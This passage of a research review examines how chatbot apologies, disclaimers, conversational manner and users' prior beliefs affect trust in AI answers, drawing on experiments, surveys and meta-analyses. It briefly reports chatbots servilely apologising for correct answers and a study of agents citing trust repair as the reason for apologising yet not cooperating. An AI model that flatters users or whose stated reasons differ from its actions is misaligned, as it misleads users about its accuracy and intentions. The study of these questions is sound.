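Chatbot users have less of this protection because they see only some of the mistakes. The robot's partner was there to check its work and could see every wrong box. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 20 of 100 answers and its user notices 5 of the errors. The chatbot seems to the user to be right 95% of the time, and it has apologised for every mistake the user knows about. Those five apologies could make it look more accurate and more conscientious than it is.

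### Whether apologies weaken the machine heuristic

When a chatbot apologises, it admits that it can be wrong, but the user has usually found the error by then and already knows this. The apology would further weaken the user's assumption that machines are accurate only if the user learned something new from it.

Rote and empathic apologies, such as "I'm so sorry, I realise this may have caused confusion", add little because they contain no information about the next answer. An explanatory apology can contain some. In Ashktorab and colleagues' conversation about the invented article, the chatbot explained that it produces answers from patterns in its training data and doesn't verify them. That applies to everything it writes, including the replacement reference in the same message, so a user who took the explanation seriously would have checked the new reference too. In the script, Alice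 instead thanked the chatbot and said that it sounded right.

Of the people who rejected an explanatory apology, 7% said the explanation made the chatbot less credible, while 4.5% of those who chose one said it made the chatbot more trustworthy. A similar admission can therefore raise or lower trust.

An apology may also be poor evidence that the chatbot made an error. Ashktorab and colleagues criticise chatbots for being servile, accepting blame for anything the user dislikes without pushing back. If users challenge 20 answers, of which 10 are wrong, a chatbot that apologises for all 20 does not help them tell which 10 are wrong. Users who object to a right answer may trust the chatbot less and become more confident in their own mistake.

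People normally accept an apology partly because it implies that the speaker will try not to repeat the offence. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Beyond bullshit* that chatbots produce the words of an apology because they echo what people say, and probably lack the agency that would make those words matter. Still, some participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study expected the chatbot to learn from its mistake, a belief that came up in 14% of comments on the invented reference and 10% of those on the wrong time. Neither an apology nor the user's forgiveness makes a chatbot's next answer more accurate, although the chatbot may avoid repeating an error within the same conversation, and a developer may fix such errors in a later version.

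*From Apology to Action* (2026) looks for a similar mismatch in AI agents' own behaviour. It examines games in which an agent based on a language model can apologise after a bad outcome and then choose whether to cooperate. An agent might give "repair trust" as its reason for apologising and then fail to cooperate, so the study compares the stated reason with the next move, without judging whether the agent was sincere.

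Restoring trust can help users even if the machine hasn't improved. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants would have earned more if they had kept using the model after seeing its errors, so an apology that persuaded them to stay would have benefited them. The same apology from an adviser that is usually wrong would do harm. Since the wording could be identical, users would need to know the adviser's record to tell whether an apology was helping or harming them.

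There is very little evidence on whether people act on a language model's answers after it apologises. Chen and colleagues asked about intentions, and Ashktorab and colleagues about preferences. *From Apology to Action* mentions an exception, in which Turel and Cui compared how apologies by AI and by humans after errors affected reliance. Experiments with robots show that the details of an attempt to repair trust can affect behaviour. *When Robots Say No* cites one in which the timing of the attempt affected how many people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency.

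None of these experiments tested whether an apology changes belief in machines in general. To test this, researchers could have a chatbot make and correct the same error for every participant but apologise to only half of them. Participants would then see more right and wrong answers, some from the same chatbot and some from a different machine, and finish by completing a scale such as Yang and Sundar's. If apologies weaken the machine heuristic, participants who received one should score lower on the scale and be more careful with the second machine. If apologies only repair trust in the speaker, those participants should accept more of the chatbot's answers, including more of its wrong ones, and treat the second machine no differently.

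## Whether users' prior beliefs matter more than the chatbot's manner

People start with different levels of trust in machines, and a chatbot's voice, hedges and apologies can only raise or lower trust from there. On a sceptical view, there is no single default trust for conversation to strengthen or weaken. Some people think machines are objective, some think they are rigid, and many have opinions about chatbots in particular. If these beliefs largely determine how someone judges an answer, a chatbot's manner matters little.

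A sceptic who says that prior beliefs matter more than a chatbot's manner could mean that beliefs explain more of the differences in trust between people. Even if that is true, manner could still affect everyone's trust, just as heels make everyone taller even though people's heights vary by much more than the height of a heel. The sceptic could also mean that the same manner raises trust in some people and lowers it in others, depending on their beliefs. Only this stronger claim would show that there is no common default to shift.

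### A disclaimer compared with people's attitudes

The German researchers who compared a chatbot with a scientist had earlier tested whether a disclaimer makes people more critical. In October 2023, they gave 508 adults the same scenario about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read the same accurate conversation between a user and the chatbot, but a randomly chosen group first read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

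The table uses Cohen's f to show how strongly the disclaimer and participants' own views were related to their ratings. By convention, an f of .10 is a small effect and .40 is a large one. The researchers decided in advance that anything below .15 was too small to matter.

| Factor | Trustworthiness | Credibility | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | .07 | .06 | .10 |
| Attitude to chatbots | .55 | .51 | .49 |
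| Attitude to nanoparticles in sunscreen | .28 | .33 | .27 |
| Frequency of chatbot use | .28 | .24 | .18 |
| Knowledge of chatbots | .13 | .13 | .11 |

Attitudes to chatbots explained 19% to 23% of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain, while the disclaimer explained at most 1%.

One reason may be that people didn't take in the disclaimer. More than half of participants (55%) failed a check that asked what they had been told about the data sources. Excluding them didn't substantially change the results, but the remaining sample of about 230 people was too small to detect a small effect reliably. The disclaimer's wording was also general. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, the 2026 study of health information, found that warnings did lower trust, so a disclaimer's effect probably depends on what it says and whether people notice it.

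The strong association between attitudes and trust does not show that attitudes cause trust. The researchers measured attitudes instead of assigning them, and did so after participants had read the conversation, so a convincing chatbot may have improved participants' opinion of chatbots in general. The questions about liking chatbots and trusting this one also partly measure the same opinion.

The disclaimer's weak effect is poor evidence that presentation in general has little effect. The comparison is also uneven, because attitudes covered the whole range from hostility to enthusiasm, while the disclaimer was one small change to a page and not a human-like cue. In the researchers' later experiment, the unfolding chat raised perceived objectivity about twice as much as the disclaimer had lowered it.

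### When a machine label helps some people and hurts others

The sceptic has better evidence in an experiment where people's beliefs determined whether a machine label raised or lowered trust. Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, gave participants a short article for or against gender-neutral language in Germany. They told participants that either a journalist or a news algorithm had written it, although people had written both versions. They also asked how far participants agreed that machines work objectively, accurately and without bias or error.

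On average, the 394 people in the analysis trusted the two authors, a journalist and an algorithm, about equally. The regression results imply that people who scored below about 4.3 on the seven-point belief scale trusted the journalist more, while people who scored above it trusted the algorithm more. The journalist led by about 0.7 points out of 7 at the bottom of the scale, and the algorithm led by about 0.6 at the top. The average belief score was 3.8, close to the crossover point, so the opposite reactions nearly cancelled out.

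This resembles Sundar and Kim's credit card experiment, in which a machine agent had an advantage only among people who believed in the machine heuristic. Both experiments support the stronger sceptical claim for the label "machine", but not for a human-like manner. The news algorithm did not converse. To extend the claim to chatbots, researchers would need to measure people's beliefs some weeks in advance, assign the same people to a plain or a conversational machine, and check whether conversation helps one group and hurts the other.

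People's beliefs about the subject mattered more than who or what wrote the article. They rated an article more than a point higher when they agreed with it. Having an algorithm as the author reduced this bias, but only by lowering trust in articles people agreed with, not by raising trust in those they disagreed with. Attitudes to nanoparticles were also related to trust in the sunscreen chatbot. Most of the experiments on chat format used trivia or topics on which few people have strong views, so they may overstate how much format matters for controversial subjects.

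### Changing what people believe

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports two experiments that changed beliefs directly. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or a video under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video thought the models had more mental capacities and rated them as more human-like (2.62 out of 7, against 2.15 for everyone else). Yet they trusted the models' output less than people who saw the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77).

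In August 2025, another 604 people watched the same videos or none, then answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, including some of the right ones. The groups gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, and the differences between them were not significant.

The machine video made people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. Those who watched it agreed with 57% of these answers, compared with 62% across all groups, but agreed with coherent answers about as often as other participants did. This wariness is useful, but it would not protect them from an answer that is coherent but wrong. Across all groups, people agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), although the difference was not significant.

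The videos changed what people said about language models but hardly changed how much they relied on them. These results are evidence against the idea that beliefs about AI determine how people use it. But a five-minute video may be too weak to outweigh years of experience, and a disclaimer may be too small a change in presentation to show how much a chatbot's manner matters. Neither kind of experiment has compared a strong change in belief with an equally strong change in manner.

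### Daily users and occasional users

People who use the same chatbot can differ greatly in how human-like they find it, which suggests that they don't all respond to its manner alike. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) found large differences in a survey of 173 US adults who knew both ChatGPT and Google. It compared 113 people who used both every day with 60 who used Google every day but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly. The table shows average agreement on a five-point scale.

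| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I prefer ChatGPT because it is easier, despite errors | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| I prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite errors | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| I prefer ChatGPT because it is conversational, despite errors | 3.48 | 2.68 |

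Daily ChatGPT users differed significantly from the other participants on everything except their trust in Google. When they had to choose, 58% of the daily users trusted ChatGPT more than Google, while 83% of the others trusted Google more.

Both groups were judging the same product, which supports the sceptic's view. But the survey cannot show whether people use ChatGPT daily because they trust it or trust it because daily use has gone well, and its conversational manner may have first attracted them. Yazan and colleagues measured trust and human-likeness with one question each. The last three statements also combine a preference with an admission of error, so people who prefer ChatGPT may have agreed without considering the errors.

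Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who use both a chatbot and Google daily may accept a less accurate chatbot because they can check its answers on Google. Tolerating errors is less reckless if users can catch them, but in the team's later experiment on warmth, many participants did not check any answers.

Yazan and colleagues describe middle-aged adults as trusting ChatGPT more than others, but their averages do not support this. People aged 30 to 40 gave it an average trust rating of 4.26, the highest of any age group, and people aged 40 to 55 gave it 3.79, the lowest.

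Experience with a chatbot may increase trust in it, while knowledge of how it works may reduce trust. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than the rest (3.43 out of 5, against 2.85). Those who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than those who said they did not or were unsure (3.06 against 3.35).

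In the Edinburgh survey, perceived expertise was one of the best predictors of trust, while perceived human-likeness did not significantly predict it. This fits Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, in which competence raised trust far more than warmth did. The students in the survey trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising and least for entertainment and producing citations. One said they had trusted it to gather information until its references turned out not to exist.

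### A different default for each task

In earlier research, mostly on machines that did not converse, people's reactions also depended on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies that compared people's reactions to AI and to humans. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not need to be tailored to the individual.

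When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations, a medium effect. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, people preferred humans for tasks that called for personal treatment, even when they thought AI was more capable. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations in an analysis that excluded eight outlying results. Sorting tasks by how analytical or emotional they were did not identify conditions in which people preferred AI. Diagnosis is analytical, for example, but someone with an unusual illness may still want a human doctor because a machine might treat them as a typical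 case.

People's default trust in a chatbot may depend on the task, which is a serious problem for any claim about a single default. A person can ask a chatbot to add up receipts and then ask what to say to a grieving friend, in the same window and the same tone. If trust starts out high for one request and low for the other, a test that uses only one kind of task will not show how conversation affects trust in general.

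A chatbot's manner may still matter. The framework implies that people resist a machine partly because they expect it to treat everyone alike, and conversation could change that expectation. A chatbot that asks about someone's circumstances and refers back to them seems more personal than a form. Both groups in Yazan and colleagues' survey said personalised responses were their main reason for preferring ChatGPT. Conversation might therefore help most with personal tasks, as Sundar predicted in 2008, and add little where people already prefer a machine. Qin and colleagues could not test this on today's chatbots, because the studies they combined date from 2000 to 2022.

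Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people. They preferred humans by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but reactions varied greatly between situations. According to the *Descriptive Statistics* published with the study, the preference shrank from 0.42 in research published from 2015 to 2019 to 0.12 in research from 2020 onwards. By the later period, it had disappeared when people judged performance or competence, but a smaller preference remained in their feelings about AI.

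The same analysis compared AI with and without human-like features. People preferred humans by 0.07 standard deviations over human-like AI and by 0.23 over other AI. The difference was not significant (p = .32), but this is weak evidence that human-like features have no effect, because only 49 of the 440 results involved human-like AI. The estimate is consistent with those features improving reactions by almost half a standard deviation or making them slightly worse. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which covered a larger body of research with more than 119,000 people, found that human-likeness significantly influenced whether people accepted AI. But accepting AI is not the same as believing its answers, and none of these averages separate right answers from wrong ones.

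### Whether people see a tool or a person

The default may also be changing as chatbots become familiar. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report asking about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like…", with new participants in each of the 12 months of data. Over time, participants compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant and less often to a computer or search engine. The researchers' measures of human-likeness and warmth rose by 34% and 41%, while their measure of competence fell by 8%.

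This looks like the displacement argument at the scale of a country, with people coming to see AI as more human and less capable. But the fall in perceived competence is weak evidence. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to score each metaphor by how close its meaning was to words for competence. "Computer" scores higher than "friend", so a shift from "computer" to "friend" lowers the score even if people think AI is as accurate as before.

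The experiments with videos allow a more direct comparison. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the average rating of language models' cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, fell from 5.58 to 5.22 out of 7. Ratings of emotional capacities hardly changed. The two samples were recruited slightly differently, but the ratings show no sign that people were coming to see more of a mind in the models.

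In later surveys, a substantial minority of Americans reported treating chatbots socially. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI, and that a third of this group consider it a friend. In June 2026, YouGov found that one in five Americans under 30 had had an ongoing personal friendship with a chatbot. These surveys used different questions from Cheng and colleagues, so they do not show whether the earlier trend has continued.

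Trust has not risen with use. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Two thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, people had become less trusting and more worried. In the United States, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In the same month, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI.

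People may say they distrust a system but still rely on it because it is convenient. A question about trust in "AI" can also make them think of job losses, faked videos or the companies involved, as well as a chatbot's accuracy. *How the World Lives with AI*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports that people trust the tools while distrusting the companies that build them. Trust in AI could therefore fall while trust in a chatbot's answers stays stable or rises.

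### A belief about machines or about chatbots

The machine heuristic is the assumption that machines are both accurate and objective, but Americans trust AI more to be accurate than to be unbiased. In a YouGov poll completed in early April 2026, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, while only 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased decisions. People can still use a mental shortcut they would not endorse in a survey, but these figures make it risky to assume that most users start out thinking a chatbot is objective.

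Users may not think of a chatbot as a typical machine either. Pew Research Center asked people what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, ahead of robots and science fiction at 8% and search engines at 3%. So for many people, the chatbot is now the standard example of AI rather than a surprising machine that talks like a person. Pew did not ask what comes to mind for the word "machine", which might be a calculator or a car.

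Someone could believe that machines are accurate but that chatbots make things up. A chatbot's hedges and apologies would then confirm the belief about chatbots without changing the one about machines. A questionnaire about machines, such as Yang and Sundar's, might then be a poor measure of how much that person trusts a chatbot. If people hold such separate beliefs, the question of whether conversation erodes trust in machines is partly out of date, because trust in chatbots no longer comes from trust in machines like calculators.

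There is some evidence that the older belief about machines still carries over. Some of the people Dabran-Zivan and colleagues interviewed applied it to a chatbot, but that was in 2023, when generative AI was new to most of them. Researchers could test this by giving the same people one scale about machines and another about chatbots, and seeing which better predicts whether they accept wrong answers. They could then have a chatbot make visible errors over several weeks and see whether both scores fall or only one.

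### What more accurate systems change

Many experiments on reliance used answers that were wrong about half the time. This lets researchers measure responses to right and wrong answers equally well, but it exaggerates how often trusting the system would mislead people. Theta's inventors acknowledge that their participants probably saw unreliable answers more often than they would in ordinary use.

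Whether people benefit from using an AI system depends partly on how often it is right. When Kim and colleagues tested people on medical questions, those who used a system that gave wrong answers half the time, without hedging, were less accurate than those without AI. If people accepted a better system's answers at the same rates, using it would improve their accuracy once it was right more than about 75% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would answer about 86% of questions correctly, compared with 77% without it.

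The same readiness to agree can therefore be a mistake in the experiment and sensible with a more accurate system. With that system, accepted errors would fall from about a third of all answers to about 3%. But people would still accept two thirds of the errors it made, and those could be the ones with the worst consequences. Findings about discernment stay relevant longer than findings that people relied on a system "too much", because how much reliance is too much depends on the system's accuracy.

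Even discernment may change, because better systems make different mistakes. A reader who doesn't know the subject can still catch an answer that contradicts itself, as Theta's users often did. If newer models make fewer errors of that kind, a larger share of their errors will be coherent and hard to spot. Frequent users could then reasonably come to trust a chatbot because of its record, but have less practice at noticing when it is wrong.
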